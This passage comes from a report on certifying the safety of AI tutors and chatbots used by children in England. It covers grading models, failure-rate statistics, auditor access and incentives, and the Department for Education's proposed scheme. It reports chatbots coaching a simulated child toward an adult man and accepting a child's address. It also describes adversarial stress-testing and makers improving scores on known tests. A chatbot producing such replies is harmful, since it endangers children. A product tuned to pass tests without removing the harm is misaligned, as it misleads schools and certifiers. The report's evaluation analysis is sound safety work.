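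*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark with 715 single questions and 100 longer conversations, reports separate results for each type. A certificate should do the same, because an average over both would mostly reflect the single questions, which are easier. None of these tests reproduces months of use, so slow harms such as dependence remain largely unmeasured.

### Judging the replies and reaching a verdict

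Researchers have a second AI model grade the 32,555 conversations against the rubric because there are too many to read by hand. Mock and colleagues checked their grading model against ten clinicians on 30 conversations. It matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied. Only 58 cases tested the harder question of whether a relevant reply was good enough, and agreement on those was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is a respectable score for such a subjective task, but too low to treat every verdict as correct.

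Arif and colleagues chose their judge partly because it agreed with six other AI models and was consistent and affordable. It was also the strictest, though they do not present strictness as a sign of accuracy. Agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models may share blind spots. Torney worries that a judge may also share blind spots with the chatbot it grades. Liao and colleagues used one OpenAI model to grade another, along with its competitors. They acknowledge that relying on a single judge may have biased the results towards or against particular companies.

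A rubric should also not credit a chatbot just for recognising a crisis, because a chatbot can recognise one and still respond badly. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still received five or more flags in 82.5% of them. Mock and colleagues found something similar when they read the working notes that nine models produced before replying. When the notes mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for every step the rubric required, 58% of replies failed, close to the 66% when the notes did not mention the risk. When the notes included a plan for every step, 14% failed.

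The assessor then has to turn thousands of grades into a verdict, and the result depends heavily on the counting rules. With the safety instruction, 15% of replies in *SAFE-Teen* failed on emotional dependence, 67% met the criterion in part and 18% met it fully. The pass rate is therefore 85% if partial passes count and 18% if they don't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in 46.7% of Liao and colleagues' conversations, but five or more in 10.0%. A company could quote whichever figure suited it, so a scheme should fix the rule before testing starts.

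If a rating averaged scores across areas, excellent privacy settings could make up for dangerous advice. The Institute therefore lets a severe harm determine the overall rating if it occurs often enough. It currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The EDDS Institute also does not let strength in one area offset failure in another, and its audits end in a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. KORA combines its results into a grade from A to E. No app earned an A, and 47% of the conversations failed.

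A parent can reasonably treat a low grade as a warning, but can't tell from a high grade whether the tests included an anxious ten-year-old or how often the product may still fail.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tutor gets through 300 test conversations without a failure. It may be perfect, or it may fail occasionally and have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is therefore the solution of

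(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the tutor could still fail 10,000 times in a million conversations. This assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the 1% bound applies to the detected failures, and the true rate could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%, or 12,500 failures in a million conversations.

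| Conversations without a noticed failure | Upper bound with a perfect judge | Upper bound if the judge catches 80% | Possible failures per million in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 6.25% | 62,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 12,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.0125% | 125 |

It takes far fewer conversations to show that a product fails often than to show that it rarely does. KORA's 1,144 conversations are plenty to establish that these apps did badly on its scenarios. But if an app came through all four of its conversations on one risk, the failure rate for that risk could still be as high as 53%. (For such a small number, the 3/n shortcut breaks down and the full equation is needed.)

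A chatbot that detects 95 out of 100 crisis disclosures meets the Institute's 95% threshold, but its true miss rate could be about 10%. An assessor would need to see the chatbot detect 59 disclosures in a row to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of them.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the conversations are independent. If an assessor builds 300 conversations by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and the scenario largely decides the outcome, the evidence is worth little more than 30 conversations and the bound is closer to 10%. CCDH's 1,200 replies came from 60 prompts, so they are better evidence of how a chatbot responds to those prompts than of how it responds to what other teenagers might type.

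The sample must also resemble the use the certificate covers. If one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none, and a clean result will not show how the product handles one. The assessor should draw a separate sample for each serious risk, and preferably for each age group, and report a bound for each sample. This quickly becomes expensive, because 300 conversations for each of 26 risks in each of three age groups comes to 23,400.

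The bound also assumes that the assessor reports every attempt. A product that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test conversations without a failure. If its maker can take the test ten times in private and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. Finally, the bound applies only to the version the assessor tested, not to later versions.

Testers who spend hours trying to provoke a failure learn whether the safeguards can be bypassed and how hard that is, but not how often the product fails in ordinary use. Few children apply the sustained pressure that produced the 15% safe-reply rate, so that figure does not imply that 85% of children's conversations go wrong. The 43.3% failure rate in *SAFE-Teen* does not describe ordinary chats either, because clinicians wrote every scenario around a risk. Conversely, a thousand homework sessions without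 a failure are little evidence of what a determined 15-year-old could get from the same tutor. A certifier needs both an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use and a search for the worst the product will do, and should publish the results separately.

### How much the assessor can see

An outside tester sees only what the product does. Liao and colleagues could measure how often each chatbot gave harmful replies, but could not tell whether the cause was its training, its hidden instructions or the design of the app. The Institute had to guess how ChatGPT's parental alerts work by looking at which accounts set them off. An auditor with access to the company's systems could read the rule that triggers an alert and check how many real alerts the company had sent.

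Real conversation logs would be even more useful. To build a representative sample, an assessor needs to know how children write, how often crises occur and how long conversations last, and the logs would show all three. The logs are also among the most sensitive records a company holds about children, so an auditor would probably have to examine them on the company's premises or see only versions with personal details removed.

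Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first and lowest level, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can mainly describe how a particular system behaves. At the second, the auditor sees more unpublished information, relies less on the company's word and looks more widely at how the company manages risk. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

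These levels would show parents and schools how far the certificate for a children's product relies on the maker's own account. If a product does well in conversation tests but its maker withholds the logs, the certificate should record that. The EDDS Institute treats restricted access as a risk in itself, which discourages companies from withholding awkward records.

The EDDS Institute mainly argues that assessors should check what a system does instead of relying on its documents. In its audits of ten school platforms, it compared policies with technical inspections and walkthroughs of the software, and marked each control as demonstrated, partial or not evidenced. The items companies could not produce included completed data protection impact assessments and evidence of security testing. The institute calls the current system "inverted" because schools adopt products before they discover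 the risks.

KORA's results support this. It checked 22 features of each app's design, such as sign-up and account settings, and found them middling but not alarming. It found more serious problems, which no privacy policy would have revealed, once the simulated child started talking. Seven of the 11 apps coached the child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted the child's full name, address and school routine without cautioning the child.

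Assessors still need documents, because conversation tests can't show who at the company reads the alerts or whether staff fix reported faults. One EDDS audit covered an early-years platform that used AI to summarise children's behaviour and development. The platform scored well on organisational governance and security, but the auditors found two faults that chatting with the software would not have revealed: its data protection assessment was incomplete, and users logged in with a single check, such as a password.

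### When the product changes

The Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is a rare test of a chatbot before and after an update. The Institute ran a full set of tests in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched the new teen version on 18 August. Testers then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account, using more than 4,000 in all. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play, but others got worse. After the update, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. OpenAI had presented the update as a safety improvement, so a certifier cannot assume that earlier results still hold after such an update.

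A certificate should name the version and settings it covers and list the changes that end it. Replacing the underlying model is the clearest case, because it can alter every reply. The same should apply when a company loosens a filter, rewrites the hidden safety instructions, adds memory or a companion character, opens the product to younger children, or changes how it checks ages or alerts adults. A new colour scheme or a corrected spelling list shouldn't matter. Small changes to the model or its instructions are harder to judge, because they may have effects that even the maker did not expect.

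According to Torney, retesting everything each time is impractical because a full assessment can take weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring between deeper reviews, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

Automated monitoring can catch large changes with fairly few conversations. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, a nightly run of 60 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But an assessor would need more than 20,000 conversations with each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence. A workable schedule might combine a short automated test every night, a larger one before each new model, and a full human assessment once a year. The certifier should keep some of the test conversations secret and replace them regularly, because a company can improve its score on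 a known test without removing the underlying harm.

Incident reports cover what tests leave out, including real children, months of use and situations that no scenario writer imagined. They can't provide a failure rate, since most bad conversations go unreported and a burst of complaints may follow a news story. But one credible report can justify a new test. KORA found that some of the worst failures had already appeared in lawsuits, regulators' inquiries or the press, and that companies had not fixed them. For example, Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. A certifier could turn every confirmed incident into a permanent test to catch the same fault if it returns.

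Medical device regulators have a way to handle software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. It can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application, but other significant changes still need one. The European Union's AI Act similarly lets high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale change without a new assessment, if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first one.

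The maker of an AI tutor could agree a plan of this kind with its certifier. The plan might let the maker tighten filters at any time, and replace the model if the new one passed the same tests for every risk and age group. The maker would need new approval to add a companion character or admit younger children. Under the American system, the maker runs the planned tests itself. That would be a weakness here, so the certifier could run the secret part of the test before each new model reaches children.

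## Who may certify, and England's planned scheme for school AI

Certifiers need to know how to do all this testing and be willing to fail a paying client. In the United Kingdom, no general law stops a company from testing chatbots, designing a logo and selling certificates, so a school that sees "certified" on a supplier's website has to ask who did the certifying. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* describes firms racing to advertise AI audits and raises the prospect of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI sells accredited audits and so benefits from the comparison, but the concern is fair, because without accreditation a buyer has only the certifier's word that it is competent.

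### How a certifier earns accreditation

UKAS accredits a certification body for specific kinds of work, such as certifying management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, not for AI in general. It examines the body's procedures and the competence of its staff, then watches its auditors assess a real client (a "witnessed assessment"). If satisfied, UKAS grants accreditation for that work and then checks the body regularly.

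UKAS first had to define a good AI audit, so it set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists. By September 2025, more than 20 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, it was witnessing assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were close to finishing the accreditation process, and another 12 were working through their applications. UKAS gave BSI the first accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported in March that ISOQAR had followed. LRQA, another large certifier, is now accredited too.

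The general rules for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, were not written with AI in mind. An auditor with ten years' experience in bottling plants knows how to sample records and interview staff, but may not notice that a company tested its chatbot on the same questions it used in training. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). UKAS says that these requirements support a harmonised approach to technical competence, so that a certificate from one body should mean much the same as one from another.

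ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on impartiality. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation body, reproduces the clause. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or act as a client's external data protection officer, because it could then be auditing its own work. For example, an auditor may tell a tutoring company that its risk assessment omits emotional dependence, but may not write the missing section.

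These rules apply to bodies that certify a company's management system. A scheme that certifies AI tutors as products would come under ISO/IEC 17065 instead, and its assessors would need to know about safeguarding, child development and the statistics of rare failures. A certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 may have none of that expertise. UKAS would have to decide what competence the new work requires and then assess the certifier again.

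### BSI's tests of AI products

BSI already sells AI assessments that go beyond the management-system certificate. In its AI performance assessment, BSI tests a company's adapted large language model against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. Its AI risk management assessment covers how a company identifies and controls an AI product's risks. BSI also certifies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, through an audit and tests of safety, security and reliability. That certification comes from AIUC, an American company that also works on insurance for AI agents.

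The performance assessment is the closest match for an AI tutor, because most tutors are general-purpose models that a company has adapted. But BSI calls it an assessment and uses the word "certification" only for the agents. Its short descriptions of the three services do not mention children. A school shown a good result would need to ask whether BSI's testers posed as ten-year-olds, how many conversations they held and how many failures BSI allowed. A good result on risk management would give even less evidence of how the tutor replies.

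### The 2025 roadmap for AI assurance

The government calls this work AI assurance, meaning measuring whether an AI system can be trusted and telling others the result, and it wants more companies to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British market has more than 524 companies and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent assessors make up a fairly small share of this market, which also includes companies that check their own systems.

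ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an article from the accountants' professional body, describes four problems that officials found: the quality of assurance is uncertain, skilled people are scarce, assessors struggle to get the information they need, and AI changes faster than their methods. Akerlof's lemons problem therefore also applies to auditors, except that a company that only wants a logo may prefer a careless auditor.

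The government considered three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What someone would check | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify professionals | An individual's training, skills or experience | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and auditors get a clear career path | Training providers would have to create the courses, and AI may outpace them |
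| Certify processes | One method that a firm uses, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Brings some consistency quickly and could open foreign markets | Costly for small firms, and fixed methods may go out of date |
| Accredit firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency, judged by UKAS | Gives good firms a recognised mark that buyers can look up | The technical standards it depends on are few and narrow |

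The government chose to start with AI assurance professionals. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, it wants to build skills and voluntary standards first, and sees certifying processes and accrediting firms as longer-term goals. It thought it was too early even for a regulated professional body, so for now it is only preparing for one.

This order makes some sense, because an accredited firm still needs competent people and UKAS cannot judge firms against standards that nobody has written. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) explains that making an occupation a profession usually involves training or certification, and can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. The code of conduct may matter most for children's products. If a professional body can strike off an auditor who signs a false report,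 the auditor has a personal reason to refuse when an employer wants a pass. Without that power, an auditor's certificate shows only that they took a course or passed an exam.

Qualified people can also do inadequate work. If a client pays for 60 test conversations when the risk requires 3,000, a certified auditor may run the 60 correctly and report them honestly. A school could not tell from the auditor's qualification that the sample was too small, but it might be able to tell from process certification that covered sample sizes.

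On 9 June 2026 the government launched a consortium to carry out the plan, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year work: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for each kind of assurance job, and a map of the data that assessors need from their clients. A professional certification scheme would come later, probably beginning with AI auditors.

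The consortium's leading members have interests in the outcome. BCS says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap, and it already sells professional certificates. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. It represents companies that build, buy and use AI, many of which the new profession will audit. Those companies know what an audit can realistically examine, but they have reason to want a lenient code and a short list of data to hand over. techUK names no organisation that represents children or parents in its account of the consortium.

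The map of data could still help children's products a lot, because assessors badly need the logs that companies hold. The £11 million promised in the roadmap for new assurance methods is less likely to reach schools, because the UK government has focused the fund on the eight sectors in its industrial strategy, which do not include education.

### What the Department for Education proposes

The Department for Education has considered marks for school software before. Whittaker, in *DfE to test and ‘quality-mark’ education apps*, reported a plan to assess smartphone and tablet apps for younger pupils. The department later published a contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, seeking a board of experts to help set product quality standards, which it called "kitemarks". The board's first job was to write criteria for judging evidence that a product helps teaching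 and learning. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reported that a later government-funded pilot found schools had a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs.

The new proposal is mainly about safety. On 10 November 2026, the department opened a consultation titled "Introducing a certification scheme for assuring edtech and AI product safety", which will accept responses until 4 February 2027. Lucas traces the plan to a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office found recurring compliance gaps.

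The proposals extend well beyond chatbots. Tes mentions AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and management information systems, the databases where schools keep pupils' records. Lucas adds filtering tools. Each needs a different kind of assessment. An assessor can test a tutor by talking to it and a filter by trying to reach blocked material. A records database may hold every pupil's medical notes without interacting with children, so its main risks are leaks and misuse. If all these products carried the same logo, a teacher could easily assume the assessor had checked them all for the same dangers.

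The Department for Education would run the scheme itself. UKAS-accredited assessors would examine the products, and the suppliers being assessed would help fund the scheme through fees. This gives the scheme the full chain behind a traditional safety mark. It also relies from the start on accreditation, which the 2025 roadmap had put off because there were too few standards. The department has written its own standards, but an assessor would still have to turn words such as "effectively" and "minimise" into pass marks.

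Outside assessors matter because the department has an interest in which products pass. Ministers have encouraged schools to adopt AI, and a long list of failed products would embarrass them. The department also sponsors Oak National Academy, a public body that makes an AI lesson-planning assistant. If the scheme covers teachers' tools, Oak will be able to apply for a mark that the department owns. An independent assessor could fail Oak's assistant more easily than a civil servant could, provided the department cannot overrule the result.

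The department expects to need at least 18 months to build the scheme. Even if work began on the day the consultation closed, the scheme would not open before August 2028. A pupil who started secondary school in September 2026 would be about to enter Year 9 by then. Companies will replace their models several times before the scheme opens, and the department may well revise the standards again, as it did within a year of first publishing them.

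Eighteen months is also a short time to train assessors. The UK government's *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (2026) counts 1,123 edtech companies in the UK. If 600 products apply in the first year and each takes 15 working days to assess, the work would take 9,000 days, or about 45 full-time assessors, not counting retests after updates. techUK estimates that more than 12,000 people work in British AI assurance, but it also reports a shortage of people who combine technical, legal and ethical skills with knowledge of a particular sector. Assessing an AI tutor requires all of these.

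### What schools, suppliers and campaigners want

Schools have been asking for help with these decisions. School leaders told MPs in September 2026 that they were struggling to respond to the growth of AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). A week before the consultation opened, the education minister Paul Waugh said schools wanted to be certain the products they bought were safe, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). Waugh also said the government was working on a code of practice and was worried about products that use game-like features to increase screen time.

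No certificate can provide certainty, and a school that expects it may stop checking. The UK Safer Internet Centre said in a statement, which Powell republished on 23 November, that schools already carry a great deal of responsibility and need more support, "not just more expectations". A certificate could reduce that load if it saved thousands of schools from repeating the same technical checks, but each school would still have to configure the product, train its staff and respond to alerts.

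Suppliers are likely to be divided over certification because its cost is a much heavier burden for small companies. Suppose certification costs £20,000 a year in fees and staff time, and each school that buys a product brings in £600 of profit. A supplier would need 34 extra schools to recover the cost, which is growth of less than 1% for a company with 5,000 schools but 68% for one with 50. According to ICAEW, the government noted in its roadmap that the time and cost of certifying cybersecurity products had deterred many firms. If small suppliers stay out for this reason, schools will learn little about a product's safety from its lack of a mark.

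Campaigners were pressing for compulsory rules well before the consultation. In *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the charity 5Rights Foundation criticised ministers for rejecting amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. Ministers had promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools. The November proposals go further by also covering records systems and filters, but the scheme is voluntary, and 5Rights wanted an enforceable standard.

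5Rights also wants independent evidence that products help children learn. During the debate, the minister Baroness Smith replied that whether a tool improves learning "is not a universal yes or no question". She is right, because the same maths tutor may help one class and distract another. Evidence is still needed, but it should specify the pupils and subjects for which a product has worked. A safety certificate could leave open whether a product improves learning if this was clear on the certificate. Otherwise schools may read it as a recommendation to buy.

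The charity also points out that a child using Google Classroom for a geography lesson can quickly end up in other online environments that are less secure or that the school does not oversee. The school would learn nothing about those environments from a certificate for Google Classroom unless the assessor followed the links a pupil would follow.

The EDDS Institute wants assessors to check how systems behave, not just their documents. It also asked Parliament's Education Committee for a standard way to disclose risks. UKAS accreditation guarantees neither, because UKAS judges whether an assessor follows the scheme's rules competently. If those rules required only policies and test reports written by the supplier, an accredited assessor could follow them without using the AI tutor.

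### Will suppliers volunteer?

Joining would be voluntary at first, though ministers may legislate if too few suppliers join. One argument is that few would hold out, because once the best suppliers display a mark, schools start to wonder about the others, so the next best join too, until only the worst are without one. This depends on schools knowing about the mark, noticing when it is missing and being able to buy something else. A school halfway through a three-year contract, for example, may not switch even if it notices that the mark is missing.

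England already has a small voluntary scheme of this kind for the filters that schools use to block harmful websites. Suppliers can begin by completing a self-declaration form, such as iboss' *Appropriate Filtering Provider Response* (2025), in which they mark an item green if they can confirm that their service fully meets it. The UK Safer Internet Centre publishes the completed forms on its website. It also offers a further step that it calls "accreditation", although the usual term in standards would be certification, because it concerns a product. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Accredited Filtering Scheme* explains that the centre interviews the supplier about its answers, tests the filter on several devices and operating systems, and asks two existing users for feedback. The process takes up to two months, and successful suppliers receive a logo and a public listing.

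The centre has accredited a first wave of suppliers and said it was working on more, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *Filtering accreditation scheme and provider responses*. Suppliers have a good reason to take part, because schools in England have had a statutory duty since 2016 to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring. Every school therefore needs a filter it can defend to inspectors, but no school has to buy an AI tutor. The interview and device tests add information to a supplier's form, but two users are a very small sample. If a fifth of a filter's customers were unhappy, two chosen at random would both be satisfied 64% of the time.

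The department's proposals cover filters too, so a supplier could end up paying for two assessments of the same product, and schools would see two marks. The department could avoid this by accepting the centre's test results or by taking over the scheme, but the centre's assessors might first need UKAS accreditation.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. The scheme grades internet-connected devices on four levels, and makers can join by declaring that a device meets the first level's basic requirements, such as a unique default password and software updates. For the second level, the maker also declares that it designed the device with security in mind. An approved laboratory examines the software at the third level and tries to break into the device at the fourth. Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the first level before they go on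 sale in Singapore, but the label is voluntary for most other consumer devices. Finland and Germany recognise the labels, and in 2024 the agency introduced a similar scheme for medical devices.

An English scheme with levels could let small suppliers join early and move to higher levels later. But on a children's product, a label based on the maker's own declaration might reassure parents as much as one based on a test. A low level is also easier to justify for a device's password security than for a chatbot's reply to a suicidal child. The department could instead charge small suppliers a lower fee and require the same tests for severe harms from every supplier.

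The US Cyber Trust Mark shows that a voluntary scheme can stall before companies have decided whether they want it. Its design closely resembles the English proposal. The Federal Communications Commission, a government agency, owns the mark. Accredited outside bodies assess internet-connected devices, and makers pay. The commission adopted the rules in March 2024, and the White House launched the mark in January 2025. The testing company UL Solutions was to coordinate the scheme, but the commission opened an investigation into its links with China, and UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. The commission then had to look for a new coordinator, and no product had yet carried the mark.

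Makers never had the chance to apply, so this failure is weak evidence about demand. It shows how much can depend on one organisation. The Department for Education avoids the American problem by running its scheme in-house, but this makes the scheme depend on ministers staying interested. Keir Starmer's government, which published the AI assurance roadmap in September 2025, left office before the end of 2026.

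The department could raise uptake without a new law. Most schools are public buyers, and they already have to follow its statutory guidance on child protection unless they have good reason not to. If the department used that guidance to tell schools to choose certified AI products or record why they had not, suppliers would quickly come under pressure to get their products certified. It could do the same in the purchasing frameworks it recommends to schools.

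Ministers will also have to define low uptake. Suppose three large suppliers serving 70% of pupils join and 300 small ones stay out. Uptake is then 70% by pupils but 1% by companies. If the department chooses its measure after seeing the results, it can justify either legislating or leaving the scheme voluntary, so it should publish the measure, the threshold and the decision date before the scheme opens.

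## Who pays the auditor and whether it changes the verdict

Under England's proposals, suppliers would help fund the scheme that assesses their products. In most certification, the supplier already chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor that fails a product risks losing a customer.

### When leniency pays

Let F be the fees a certifier keeps by passing an unsafe product and would lose by failing it. Let p be the chance that someone later exposes the false pass, and L the cost of exposure to the certifier, including damages, lost clients and perhaps lost accreditation. Leniency pays when

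F > p × L.

Suppose the maker of an unsafe AI tutor will pay its certifier £100,000 over the next five years, but will leave if the tutor fails certification. If the certifier passes the tutor and is exposed, it will lose £1,000,000. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is £50,000, so the certifier gains £50,000 on average by passing the tutor. At 10% it breaks even, and above 10% it is financially better off failing the tutor.

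For children's chatbots, p is probably low. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the chatbot, and show that a competent assessor would have found the fault. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 40% and 25%, p is 5%.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so L is capped at the certifier's assets. A new certifier with £500,000 in assets breaks even at a p of 20% rather than 10%. A large certifier with thousands of clients has far more to lose from a scandal and gains relatively little from any one client's fees.

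The same calculation applies to a certifier that skimps on work. If it charges for 3,000 test conversations but runs only 60, F is the money it saves. The privacy-seal company TRUSTe, for example, skipped yearly checks it had promised.

Letting makers choose their certifier can get unsafe products certified even when every certifier is honest. Suppose five certifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe AI tutor, and their errors are independent. A maker that tries them in turn until one passes the tutor has a 41% chance of getting a certificate.

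Reformers can lower F by limiting what a certifier earns from a client or by taking the choice of certifier away from the supplier. They can raise p by repeating some of the certifier's tests or publishing its reports, and raise L through legal liability or the threat of expulsion from the scheme.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects verdicts comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some plants and compared them with the rest over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

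The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned just under half to a new system, and the others, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year. Control plants paid their auditors about 24,000 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many of those auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned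 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of control plants to measure how honest ordinary audits were. They found 44% of readings above the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 15%, so the auditors had hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

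The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms had clients in both groups and reported more violations at the plants randomly assigned to them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives overcame most of the bias, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

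Plants with honest auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This result is less solid than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, since almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator closed plants, or threatened to, mainly when pollution was many times over the limit.

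Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers argue that the changes support one another, since an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the figures if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

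Under the old system, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But the regulator rarely looked closely at the reports, so the chance of catching a false one was close to zero and the threatened penalty hardly mattered.

### What an AI scheme could copy

An AI scheme could easily copy the check on whether the auditor did the work. The scheme owner could require full transcripts of the test conversations and compare their times with the supplier's server logs, which would expose an auditor who billed for 3,000 conversations but held only 60.

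An auditor's verdict is harder to check for a chatbot than for a factory's pollution. The Gujarat engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days after the auditor. A chatbot may have changed in ten days, and even an unchanged one gives varying replies. Suppose an auditor finds one failure in 300 conversations and a second assessor finds five in another 300. Even if both did identical work, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the scheme owner could not accuse the auditor of wrongdoing on that evidence.

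A second assessor could instead grade the auditor's stored transcripts without seeing the original grades. Both would then be judging the same replies, but they could still disagree, as Mock and colleagues found their AI grader and clinicians did. One disputed transcript therefore proves little, but an auditor who grades more generously than other auditors across 20 products should have to explain why. Accuracy bonuses would be riskier here than in Gujarat, because there is no objective reading to match and auditors would learn to guess the second assessor's opinions.

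Software also makes it easier to test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be difficult in a factory, but the owner of an AI certification scheme could build a dummy AI tutor, disable its self-harm filter, and submit it under an invented company name, already knowing the right verdict.

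Compulsion is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Plants there had to be audited, whereas a supplier in a voluntary scheme can withdraw if it is assigned a strict assessor. The regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An AI maker that fails a voluntary assessment may keep selling its product.

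### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as the notified body (outside assessor) it needed for the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. The design specified a gel made by Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP was filling implants with an unapproved gel.

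TÜV Rheinland made 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without recording a breach, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors found the unapproved gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

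TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's procedures and its design file. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its legal role was to verify those procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. PIP's staff did conceal the unapproved gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming, and the company deleted purchases of it from its computer records.

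But PIP did not forge purchases of the approved Nusil gel. Its records showed that it bought none in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, according to France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, 2023). TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. They could have discovered the fraud by comparing the two figures and then visiting unannounced, or by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

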